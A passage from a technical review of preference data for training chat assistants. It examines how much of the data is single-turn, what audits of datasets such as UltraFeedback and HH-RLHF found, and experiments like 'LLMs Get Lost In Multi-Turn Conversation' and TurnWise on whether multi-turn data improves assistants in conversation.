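The natural comparison for all these averages is how people talk to assistants when nobody is paying them. Suh and Chang describe several public logs of such conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from 2023 on the Chatbot Arena website, including chats with a single model. The first release of WildChat has about a million from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to share their data. ShareChat has 143,000 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial chatbots had made public. None of the three has preference labels, so a developer who wants comparisons must add replies and a judge.

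ShareChat contains 660,000 turns, or about 4.6 per conversation if a turn means a message and its reply. This is above Meta's averages and far above Chatbot Arena's 1.3, but people choose which conversations to share, and they seem more likely to share a long one that went well than a quick question.

Suh and Chang also tested whether a classifier could tell which of the three logs an English conversation came from. Given only the number of turns, it was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The typical conversation must therefore have a similar number of turns in all three logs, although a few very long ones could still make the averages differ.

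The classifier did much better with the words themselves, reaching 69 per cent accuracy from the user's first message alone. In a larger test with seven datasets, where it again saw only the users' side, HH-RLHF was the easiest to recognise. The classifier identified 86 per cent of HH-RLHF's conversations, compared with 26 per cent for the newer release of WildChat. HH-RLHF has the follow-up messages that most preference datasets lack, but its messages still look different from those of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The red-teaming probably explains some of this difference, and the age of the data may too, since Anthropic collected it before ChatGPT existed.

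### One mixture worked through

Developers often train on several datasets at once. RLHFlow, an open project for training reward models and assistants, assembled a popular mixture. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the eight sources of one version, which total 796,391 pairs. The prompt counts and judges below come from Dong and colleagues, who developed the mixture and whose own list has two more sources.

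| Source | Pairs | Share of pairs | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 42.7% | 63,591 | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 20.3% | 76,086 | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 115,396 | 14.5% | 115,092 | People |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.7% | 31,003 | People |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.7% | 8,592 | People |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3.4% | 6,975 | People |
| Capybara | 14,811 | 1.9% | 14,740 | GPT-4 |
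| Orca | 6,926 | 0.9% | 6,791 | GPT-4 |

The estimated multi-turn share is roughly 12 per cent. HH-RLHF, the largest source of conversations, accounts for 14.5 per cent of the data, but a quarter to a third of its pairs are probably opening turns. Removing them leaves about 10 or 11 per cent, and Capybara's dialogues add at most 1.9 points.

The multi-turn share of the mixture depends heavily on how UltraInteract is counted. UltraInteract contains reasoning problems that a model works through in a series of actions, and its pairs contrast correct and incorrect actions or whole sequences of them. Most people wouldn't call this a conversation, since no user changes their mind or asks for something new. If every UltraInteract pair is counted as multi-turn, the share is about a third. Some prompts in the other sources may also include earlier turns, which would raise it slightly.

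The mixture's single-turn share also depends on whether we count pairs or prompts. HH-RLHF has about one pair per prompt, while UltraFeedback has more than five, because four replies can form six different pairs. The helpful part of HH-RLHF is about 36 per cent of the mixture when measured by prompts. Pairing every reply with every other made the mixture look much more single-turn, and this would affect a model trained on all the pairs equally. Weighting each prompt equally would remove the effect.

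GPT-4 judged about 66 per cent of the pairs. Removing them would raise HH-RLHF's share to 42 per cent, but it would also remove Capybara, the only other source made up of dialogues.

### Why so much of the data is single-turn

Developers reuse one another's prompts, so a choice somebody made years ago for a different purpose can persist through several generations of data. UltraFeedback took its prompts from earlier collections, including TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and FLAN, a compilation of language tasks, neither of which was a record of conversations. Olmo 3's developers then took 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback. Skywork-Reward consists of pairs selected from older preference datasets.

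A dataset of conversations becomes single-turn if a developer keeps only the first turn of each one. Graf and colleagues did this with multi-turn conversations to get starting prompts for their own synthetic data. They had a good reason, because they were going to build new conversations around those prompts.

Cheap AI feedback adds to the tilt towards single-turn data. Dong and colleagues call human feedback extremely expensive and say that open projects usually can't afford it. AI feedback works for conversations too, but a single-turn dataset needs only a fixed list of prompts, and a developer can add thousands of pairs by generating more replies to them. A second turn needs a message from a user who has seen the first reply. Graf and colleagues point out that simulating such users is difficult and collecting real conversations at scale is expensive.

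The annotation task also affects how many turns a dataset has. Visitors to the original Chatbot Arena only had to send one message and vote, and the website suggested continuing only to people who couldn't decide. Reddit voters judged comments that replied directly to a post, and OpenAI's summarization annotators had one text to consider. Longer tasks require more attention. In Llama 3's general English data, the average user message and reply total about 310 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the average example has about 1,000, mostly from earlier conversation that the annotator had to read or help write.

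Popular benchmarks give developers little reason to pay for multi-turn data. AlpacaEval 2, which Dong and colleagues used to test their assistant, has 805 single-turn prompts. They also used MT-Bench, which has a second turn, but its follow-up question is the same whatever the assistant said first. AlpacaEval 2 is the only benchmark under "chat" in the main results for Olmo 3 Instruct. The model's developers added multi-turn preferences anyway because they expected users to hold conversations, but a team that chose its data purely by those scores could easily have left them out.

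These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Meta's data at least shows that comparisons don't have to be single-turn. Meta paid annotators to hold conversations and got nearly four turns per dialogue.

### The 2025 audit

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open datasets that developers use for DPO: the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a general mixture called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sort the prompts by task and rate their difficulty and quality. They also labelled language and safety, but not the number of turns.

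Requests for information were the largest group in all four general datasets, at 51 per cent of HelpSteer, 49 per cent of UltraFeedback, 38 per cent of Tülu 3 and 37 per cent of ORPO. Mathematics came second overall, with 29 per cent of ORPO and 17 per cent of Tülu 3. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2 to 6 per cent each. People often do these tasks over several messages, so the choice of tasks may be another reason the data has few multi-turn conversations.

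The model rated more than three-quarters of the prompts as good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer, where 35 per cent were average or worse because they lacked context or left the user's aim unclear. Low-rated prompts aren't necessarily a fault in training data, because real users write vague prompts and an assistant has to learn to handle them.

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels by scoring both replies in each pair with a reward model from Dong and colleagues. The model gave the chosen reply the higher score in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs in the four general datasets. The share was higher in the code dataset, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a slightly less helpful explanation. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common and harm training.

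The disagreement doesn't show whether the labels or the reward model were wrong. Reward models often fail to predict people's choices, especially between similar replies. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness model agreed with Meta's annotators on 81 per cent of pairs where one reply was significantly better, but on only 55 per cent where the difference was negligible. Fairly good labels and a fairly good reward model would probably agree about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, so a quirk of the first is a less likely explanation, but both models could be biased towards the same kind of reply. The UltraFeedback result is more informative because the first reward model disagreed with many of the dataset's labels even though its training mixture included UltraFeedback.

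Djuhera and colleagues then combined their ratings to select pairs from all five datasets. Their mixture, UltraMix, is 30 per cent smaller than the Tülu 3 data, but training on it gave better results on key benchmarks. Filtering on prompt quality or reward scores alone was not enough. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions, so if the filter had removed pairs that taught conversational skill, the scores would hardly show the loss.

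## Four views on what preference data needs

A mostly single-turn preference dataset is a problem only if conversation requires something that single messages can't teach. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and some think the number of turns is the wrong thing to worry about. Four views cover most of the disagreement. Some researchers argue for one of them explicitly. Others only imply a view through the data they used, which is weaker evidence because a team that trained on single-turn data may have had no other data.

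### Single-turn data is mostly enough

By the time preference tuning begins, an assistant has usually been trained on a great deal of dialogue, and it processes a conversation history as a longer prompt. If comparisons on single messages train it to give clear and accurate replies, there is no obvious reason for that effect to disappear by the third message. The Glasgow tenant needs the same letter whether she gives the details in one message or in four. A developer can also buy single-turn comparisons on several unrelated tasks for the price of one long conversation. The labels may be less noisy too, because the annotator has less to read and doesn't have to account for the assistant's earlier mistakes.

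Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) state a version of this view in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They argue that if earlier turns add little information to the last one, a model doesn't need multi-turn examples in training. They limit the claim to tasks with complete information, such as a mathematics problem that contains everything needed to solve it, where the user responds to a wrong answer only by saying that it is wrong. Their evidence comes from one small model trained with rewards for correct answers and no preference labels. The claim doesn't cover the tenant's conversation, because her later messages contain facts that the assistant could not have known.

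He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, test the question more directly by varying one part of a preference dataset at a time. They recommend prioritizing prompt quality over "conversational complexity", because including earlier turns slightly improved results on one test of follow-up questions but brought no broader improvement.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 rely mainly on single-turn preferences. This implies that single-turn data is enough for conversation, but neither paper argues for that view, and Olmo 3 adds some multi-turn data. Practical limits may explain the reliance on single-turn data. Lambert notes that developers sometimes treat writing prompts and comparing replies as separate jobs. If the person who writes the prompt can't also label the replies, multi-turn collection becomes impractical, because the conversation has to stop at each turn until someone else picks a reply.

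### People should judge real conversations

Users rarely say everything they need at the start, and what they say next depends on how the assistant replied. An early mistake, such as applying English law to the tenant's case, can end up in the letter if she doesn't notice it. A single-turn comparison ends before that happens. The person having the conversation also knows what she wanted from it, so she is well placed to notice when the assistant has lost track of that.

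Shani and colleagues make the most demanding version of this case. They accept that single-turn training brings significant gains, but say it doesn't give models the adaptive and long-term abilities that make human communication powerful. They therefore use comparisons between whole conversations, and their training method uses these to estimate how each reply affects the rest of the exchange.

Meta's data for Llama 2 is a large practical example of multi-turn preference data, although its annotators compared alternative replies to the same conversation history, not whole conversations. Touvron and colleagues say that, as the project went on, they collected more multi-turn samples to make the data more complex. They at most imply that users' needs emerge over turns.

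The change is also hard to see in their figures. Dialogues averaged 4.4 turns in the first weekly batch, 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, and 4.3 in the fourteenth and last. The average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, but much of that growth probably came from longer replies, which went from 159 to 259 tokens. The clearest increase was in volume, from 5,561 comparisons in the first batch to 249,356 in the last.

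Some researchers would rather train models on conversations with people who are using an assistant for their own purposes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for this approach, including the use of a user's long-term history and the feedback that users give in ordinary language. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) examines whether a model can learn from such conversations without separate preference labels. It divides each interaction into the history, the assistant's reply and the user's next message. When the tenant writes that Scotland has its own laws, her message contains a judgement of the previous reply, and nobody had to pay an annotator for it. The drawback is that users who are satisfied or have given up may not send another message.

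### Synthetic conversations can fill the gap

Other researchers agree that single-turn data is incomplete but doubt that developers can afford human labels to fill the gap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Comparing two whole conversations takes a person longer than comparing two single responses, and *MUSIC* describes this kind of human annotation as prohibitively expensive. Graf and colleagues argue for synthetic conversations and say that a small share of them in the preference data can help.

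Synthetic data also gives developers more control. If they want an assistant to cope with a user who changes her mind at the third message, they can generate thousands of such conversations instead of waiting for annotators to produce them. They can also generate a better and a worse version of the same conversation, so they already know which one to label as preferred.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and synthetic preference data as low in noise but high in bias. A model labels consistently, but any bias in its labels can affect the whole dataset. People are less consistent, and some of their errors cancel out. There are exceptions, since the crowdworkers who liked invented web links shared a bias too. Lambert adds that academic studies find synthetic preferences perform comparably to human ones, yet leading AI companies still treat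 human preference data as a competitive advantage.

"Synthetic" can refer to the user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies or the labels, and any of these can be synthetic without the others. Only the replies are synthetic in HelpSteer3-Preference, while the multi-turn part of Olmo 3's preference data has synthetic replies, labels and added user messages.

*Olmo 3* keeps each pair of conversations identical up to the last reply, to avoid ambiguous comparisons in which one conversation goes better early on and the other later. *MUSIC* favours differences spread over several turns, so supporters of synthetic data disagree about where the conversations in a pair should differ.

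### Judges, instructions and replies matter more than turns

If a developer added three earlier turns to every record but kept the same annotators, instructions and two similar replies, the model would still learn those annotators' tastes, and the labels would still not cover replies the annotators were never shown. People who hold this view would change the annotators, the instructions or the replies before adding turns.

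Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, argue that developers need to consider how they collect feedback, on which topics, from whom and for what purpose. They object to treating labels as the preferences of a generic human, because values depend on the person and the setting. So they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, and did not tell participants what makes a reply good. They acknowledge that the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

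Even better judges can't measure a preference if the replies they compare don't differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of grieving users who would like comfort that draws on their faith but see only secular replies.

A study by He and colleagues measured how much instructions can matter when the judge is a language model. They had the same model label replies under six sets of instructions, then trained an assistant on each set of labels. The simplest instruction, to score one reply at a time, led to an average benchmark score of 43.5. The most elaborate, to compare two replies using detailed guidelines and explain the scores, led to 40.3. The assistant scored 34.0 before this training, so the gap between the two instructions was about a third of the best result's total gain. Human annotators might respond differently to detailed guidance.

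The *Olmo 3* developers think the contrast between two replies matters more than the quality of either. The strongest evidence for this comes from the reasoning version of their model. Training it to imitate more outputs from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. The same kind of output helped when the developers paired it with worse replies from a much smaller model and trained on the contrast. In separate experiments for the chat version, adding more coding prompts lowered its scores on coding tests.

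He and colleagues instead recommend a moderate gap between two good replies, while Zhang and colleagues want replies that express different values. These goals can conflict. A pair with one excellent reply and one terrible reply may teach competence efficiently, but it gives people little chance to express their values. The benchmark results also come largely from single tasks, so they may understate how much conversations would add.

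### Which views fit together

Caring about who judges is compatible with wanting human conversations. PRISM and Community Alignment both have multi-turn conversations and annotators from several countries. It is also compatible with thinking that single-turn data is enough, as the recommendations in *AIR* show. Human and synthetic conversations can also be used together. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which covers AI agents that do research with people, describes training with simulated users learned from real users' histories, and calls multi-turn training data "key" to working with users. The views conflict directly only on whether single-turn data is enough and, if it isn't, whether synthetic conversations can fill the gap.

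Some of these needs are hard to combine, such as multiple turns and contrast between the replies in each turn. In PRISM, up to four different models answered a participant's opening message, but after that the participant chose between two replies from whichever model had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues found that these later replies were more alike in style and content, and their scores were closer together.

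Lambert, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, raises the concern that people who write the prompts may reward replies that agree with them, so it might be better for someone else to do the labelling. But the user is the one who knows what she wanted, and bringing in an outsider at every turn would slow the conversation.

### The questions that divide them

The first disagreement is whether single-turn training makes an assistant worse at conversation. It could make the assistant worse than it was before preference tuning, or only leave it worse than multi-turn data would have. Either result would count against the single-turn view, provided the comparison used similar tasks, replies and judges. The case for collecting or synthesising conversations would be much weaker if multi-turn data did not help even in open-ended conversations where users reveal their needs gradually. The case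 that a dataset's composition matters more than its number of turns would be weaker if adding turns helped more than changing the judges, instructions or replies.

Researchers also need to know whether final-turn comparisons provide enough training signal. If they teach an assistant to ask useful questions as well as whole-conversation comparisons do, at the same cost, the arguments in *MUSIC* and by Shani and colleagues become much weaker. If they don't, the human data for Llama 2 and the synthetic data for Olmo 3 have the same weakness, and the single-turn view is even harder to defend because its records contain no history. It would count against the view that puts composition first if final-turn comparisons failed regardless of who judged them and how much the replies differed.

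The best way to test whether human conversations are needed is to try the assistants with real people, since an assistant trained with simulated users may have learned only to satisfy simulated users. If it did worse with people than an assistant trained on human conversations, that would be evidence against the synthetic approach. Equal performance would be evidence against requiring human conversations, and would also weaken the single-turn view's argument from cost if the synthetic conversations had improved the assistant. If human and AI judges produced assistants with the same behaviour and values, the choice of judge would matter less than Kirk and colleagues suggest.

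One result from Llama 2 shows that human conversation data doesn't guarantee every conversational skill. Touvron and colleagues gave the model a detail such as a hobby in the first message and asked about it later. The model always used the detail at turn 2, but only 10 per cent of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With a separate training technique, Ghost Attention, it used the detail every time through turn 20.

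The last question is whether a dataset's composition changes what models value. The composition view would matter much less if assistants ended up with the same values after training on data from different judges, under different instructions and with different replies. If their values differed widely while the number of turns stayed the same, that would count against any claim that enough data of one format, whether single-turn, human multi-turn or synthetic, is adequate by itself. The number of turns could also affect values directly. For example, annotators might reward agreement more often after defending an opinion for several messages. Such an effect would count against treating the number of turns as a minor detail, and against letting the person in the conversation be its only judge.

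## Whether single-turn training data weakens assistants in conversation

There is good evidence that assistants do worse at many tasks when a user explains them over several messages. The evidence that single-turn training data causes this is much weaker. A model might do badly in conversation because its own earlier mistakes mislead it, regardless of its preference data.

### A task in pieces

The best-known experiment, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (preprint, Laban and Hayashi, 2025; final version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), took tasks that normally arrive as one instruction and split each instruction across several messages. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball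 fight. Later messages supply his speed, the target and the melting, one at a time. An assistant that hasn't been told about the melting might reasonably answer three hours, and must then correct its answer to five when it is told.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to suit the conversation. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They repeated each task ten times, which gave more than 200,000 simulated conversations. As a check, they also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. The models scored about 95 per cent as high on that version as on the original instruction, so cutting up and rewording the instructions did little harm by itself.

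Spreading the pieces of the instruction over several messages lowered performance much more. Laban and colleagues report that average performance fell from 90 to 65 per cent, which is a loss of 28 per cent, but they also report an average loss of 39 per cent. Their detailed results support the larger figure. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the 15 models average about 84 per cent with the full instruction and 49 per cent in conversation. The scoring even favoured conversation, because a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt.

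Splitting an instruction across messages mattered more than how many messages it was split into. In a smaller test with 31 unusually complex instructions, two models did much worse even when the instruction came in only two pieces. Laban and Hayashi found no loss in translation, which a model can handle message by message, when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time. Performance seems to drop when a later message changes what the whole answer should be.

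### Lost ability and lost reliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do the task, or that it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Laban and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using the ten runs of each instruction. They call the score of a good run (the 90th percentile) *aptitude*, and the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile) *unreliability*. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones.

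These measures probably understate the loss of ability. Where answers are either right or wrong, a model needs only two successes in ten attempts to get a perfect aptitude score. A model that fell from ten successes to two would therefore appear to have lost all its reliability but none of its ability, although most users would say it had lost the ability to do the task.

Still, the models had the knowledge they needed, since they solved the same problems in one message. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers. Restating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59 to 77 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when it received the same pieces together in a new conversation. The final message contained all the information, so the remaining shortfall probably came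 from GPT-4o's earlier replies.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a more direct test. On 107 split database tasks, a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, scored 56 per cent when it saw the whole conversation and 69 per cent when the researchers deleted its own earlier replies. It scored 76 per cent when a separate model first wrote out what the user wanted, working mainly from the user's messages. An ordinary summary of the conversation didn't help, apparently because it preserved the assistant's mistakes. But deleting the assistant's replies reduced the success rate to zero in a simulated customer-service test, where the assistant had to look things up and remember the results.

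### Reruns on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the original tasks and ran them on eight models in the autumn of 2026. Average accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent in one message to 55.4 per cent in conversation. This average includes some small open models, but four of the newer commercial models also lost a lot on some tasks and very little on others:

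| Model | Code, one message | Code, conversation | Database, one message | Database, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96% | 93% | 94% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.7-Flash | 99% | 99% | 99% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 95% | 93% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 42% |

The scoring was stricter than in the original experiment, because only the final reply counted. Even so, three of these models lost at most three points on code. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants, which people use over many messages, may have helped. If so, a model's training affects how well it performs in conversation.

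The good results on code were fragile. Gemini 3.7-Flash's score fell from 99 to 68 per cent when the simulated user added two clarifications that didn't change the task. Across all models and tasks, these clarifications lowered scores by another 4.4 points. Scores fell by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, but they also fell by 7.5 points when the whole exchange appeared in a single message. This kind of confusion therefore has little to do with the number of turns.

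### Whether the split tasks are fair

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user is "lazy". If the assistant makes a wrong assumption, the user supplies the next piece of information without correcting the mistake, and the assistant may take this as agreement. A real person told that Jay would finish his snowballs in three hours would probably say that the answer had left something out.

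They also argue that it makes sense for a model to guess early what a typical user wants and offer a provisional answer, because developers train assistants to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. On this view, the problem is a mismatch between how people express themselves and how models interpret them, and larger models or better training alone won't remove it.

The criticism of the simulated user seems fair, and Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test that does not measure ordinary use. They still expect real conversations to go worse, because real users may never supply everything the assistant needs. Simulations cannot settle the question because the simulated users neither offer helpful corrections nor omit facts the assistant needs.

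There is also some reason to doubt the size of the database losses. Five of the eight models that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested scored between 42 and 43 per cent on split database tasks despite differing widely in ability, which suggests that the scores reflect a limit in the tasks more than the models' ability. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, gpt-5.4-mini reached only 64 per cent when it received the pieces joined into one message, so it failed more than a third of the tasks without any conversation. Its score fell another 7.5 points when it received the pieces in conversation. Some detail may have been lost when the simulated user reworded the pieces.

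### What further training can repair

If models already have the ability they need, training should be able to bring it out. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, did this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They cut up maths problems as Laban and colleagues had, then trained each model in two steps:

1. The model learned from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing fact, and to answer only once it had everything.
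2. It learned to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered the same problem in one message. An unchanged copy of the same model saw the single message and served as the teacher.

The second step was needed because the first made the models wait too often. After both steps, their maths scores in conversation were 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-message scores. With a little extra training, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and software commands. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory of a maths problem given in pieces. They also report gains on harder maths and on questions about long texts.

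These results count against the claim that training can't solve the problem, at least for the simulated users in this test. They also show that a model's skill at single-turn problems can transfer to conversation once the model has practised using it in conversation. The practice material was made by cutting ordinary maths problems into pieces, and needed no preference labels or conversations with people. One weakness is that the simulated user always supplies everything in the end, so waiting works more reliably than it would with a real person.

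None of this shows that single-turn data caused the gap, since training can fix a problem it did not cause. Chen, Wu and Leskovec blame training that rewards the immediate reply, as do Liu, Zhu and colleagues. Their explanation is plausible, for the reasons Shani and colleagues give, but it applies equally to comparisons of final replies, however long the preceding conversation. Meta's preference data for Llama 3 was about 70 per cent multi-turn, yet Llama 3.1 8B kept only 62.5 per cent of its single-message performance in the original experiment, close to the average of 61 per cent for all 15 models. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that Meta's multi-turn data prevented the problem.

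### The TurnWise test

To measure the effect of training data, researchers need to compare assistants that differ only in that data. Graf and colleagues came closest to this in March 2026 with TurnWise, which includes a test of conversation and a method for making conversational training data.

For the test, Graf and colleagues took prompts from AlpacaEval, a popular single-turn benchmark, and put up to seven earlier messages on related subjects before each one. An older version of GPT-4 wrote the replies to those earlier messages. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks the assistant to describe the winning play of a championship as a commentator would. The last message makes sense by itself, so a model can answer it with or without the earlier conversation.

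GPT-4.1 judges the replies, and each model gets two scores:

- The *absolute* score is how often the model's reply in conversation beats GPT-4's reply to the prompt alone, adjusted for length. The model's AlpacaEval score uses the same opponent without the conversation, so the difference between them shows what the conversation costs.
- The *self* score is how often the model's reply in conversation beats its own reply to the prompt alone. A score of 50 means no gap, and a lower score means that the model usually does worse in conversation.

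| Model | AlpacaEval (prompt alone) | Absolute (in conversation) | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
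| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |

Both Qwen models and GPT-5.2 have almost no gap. If the test uses all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, chance could move a self score by about three points either way, so these three models' scores are hard to distinguish from 50. The Olmo models, whose developers relied mainly on single-turn data, do worse. Greater size doesn't seem to help, because in all three open families the larger model has the lower self score.

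The two scores sometimes conflict. Llama 3.1 8B does slightly better against GPT-4 when it is given the conversation, yet its replies in conversation lose to its own stand-alone replies about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano shows a similar pattern. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues adjust the absolute score for length but not the self score. Language models that judge replies often favour longer ones, so a model whose replies get shorter as a conversation goes on could get a low self score even if they are just as useful.

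### What happened when Olmo 3 trained on conversations

Graf and colleagues then made new training data. They took real opening prompts from WildChat and had GPT-4.1 write user messages to come before each one, either rewording the prompt or asking something related. GPT-4.1 wrote these messages without seeing any replies, so it didn't have to simulate a user's reactions. The researchers also made self-talk conversations, in which the simulated user changes an instruction, asks for clarification or builds on an answer.

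They added this data to the training of Olmo 3 7B during both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and preference tuning with DPO, where they labelled a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker model's. In the table below, "mixed" means the added data combines both kinds of conversation, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Absolute | Self | MMLU |
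|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before any additions | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning, plus 10,000 conversations without self-talk | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuning, plus 10,000 mixed conversations | 25.6 | 20.7 | 41.9 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning, plus the mixed data cut to one turn | 25.5 | 16.9 | 40.2 | 59.7 |
| Preference tuning, single-turn data only | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 | 68.0 |
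| Preference tuning, plus 10,000 mixed conversations | 44.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 68.1 |
| Preference tuning, plus the mixed data cut to one turn | 50.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning, plus 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 68.0 |

Single-turn preference tuning raised this assistant's conversation scores, from 10.0 to 37.4 on the absolute score and from 30.1 to 35.0 on the self score. If single-turn data did any harm, it can only be that the assistant improved less than it could have with multi-turn data.

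Adding conversations raised the scores. In fine-tuning, 10,000 of them lifted the self score by nearly 13 points but cut MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4 and made the model worse at following precise instructions. In preference tuning, 20,000 conversations lifted the self score from 35.0 to 44.2 with almost no loss in MMLU or instruction following. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning depends more on the quality of the added replies, because the model imitates them directly. The extra turns are unlikely to explain the losses in fine-tuning, since MMLU fell even further when the added data had only one turn.

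Most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra chat data rather than the extra turns. In fine-tuning, the versions cut to one turn added about 10 points to the self score, compared with 12 for the full mixed conversations. In preference tuning, they added about 4, compared with 6. The extra turns may therefore have added only about two points, too few to distinguish from chance when each result comes from a single training run.

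The AlpacaEval scores give mixed support to the case for multi-turn data. Adding single-turn preference data raised AlpacaEval by more than 7 points but the absolute score by only 1, so improvement on single prompts barely carried over to conversation. But adding full conversations raised the absolute score by only 1 point too. The gap between the two scores was 5.4 points without added data, 6.2 with full conversations and 11.5 with single-turn data.

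The strongest result for multi-turn data is the run with 20,000 conversations, which reached 43.4 on the absolute score while AlpacaEval stayed near 45. Graf and colleagues did not report results for the same data cut to one turn, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra turns and how much from doubling the added data. They call multi-turn data "vital" for strong conversation, but these experiments can't support a claim that strong.

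The test may also overstate the benefit of the training method, because both use invented messages on related subjects, and GPT-4.1 both judged the replies and wrote many of the preferred ones in the training data. All the training experiments started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The preference data for the released version of *Olmo 3* 7B already includes 10,000 synthetic conversations. Its self score is only about 4 points higher than that of the version trained without them, and the two versions may differ in other ways too.

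A larger limitation is that every final message in TurnWise is a complete request, so the assistant doesn't have to remember that the tenant lives in Glasgow or abandon advice based on English law. TurnWise measures whether an earlier conversation distracts a model from a clear request, while Laban and colleagues measured whether a model can put a request together from its parts. Training that improves one of these abilities may not improve the other.

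### Another controlled comparison

He and colleagues compared preference tuning on single-turn and multi-turn prompts. Each experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used 30,000 preference pairs and the same training method. A language model scored replies from a pool of 17 open models. Training on multi-turn pairs raised the score on the second question of MT-Bench by 0.7 but did not improve results on single-turn benchmarks.

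He and colleagues call the improvement of 0.7 marginal. It would be substantial on MT-Bench's usual ten-point scale, since the best labelling method in another of their experiments raised the overall score by only 0.8 compared with no preference tuning. But they converted some scores to a hundred-point scale, on which 0.7 would be trivial, and do not make clear which scale applies here.

The comparison also sorted existing prompts by whether they had earlier turns, so the two sets may have differed in subject and difficulty. Graf and colleagues avoided much of this problem by shortening the same conversations. People on both sides of the argument would have predicted the lack of improvement on single-turn benchmarks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks give little weight to conversation.

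## Whether comparing final replies can teach good conversation

Adding earlier turns to a preference dataset makes the prompts longer, but the judgement is usually still a comparison of final replies. This may partly explain why extra turns added so little in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues.

Comparisons of final replies have two possible weaknesses. They contain no evidence about which of two conversation histories was better, and whoever judges a reply may not foresee what it will lead to. The second seems more serious for training an assistant, and developers can reduce it without asking anyone to compare whole conversations.

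### What a shared history hides

Suppose a reward model's score has two parts:

score = f(history) + g(history, reply)

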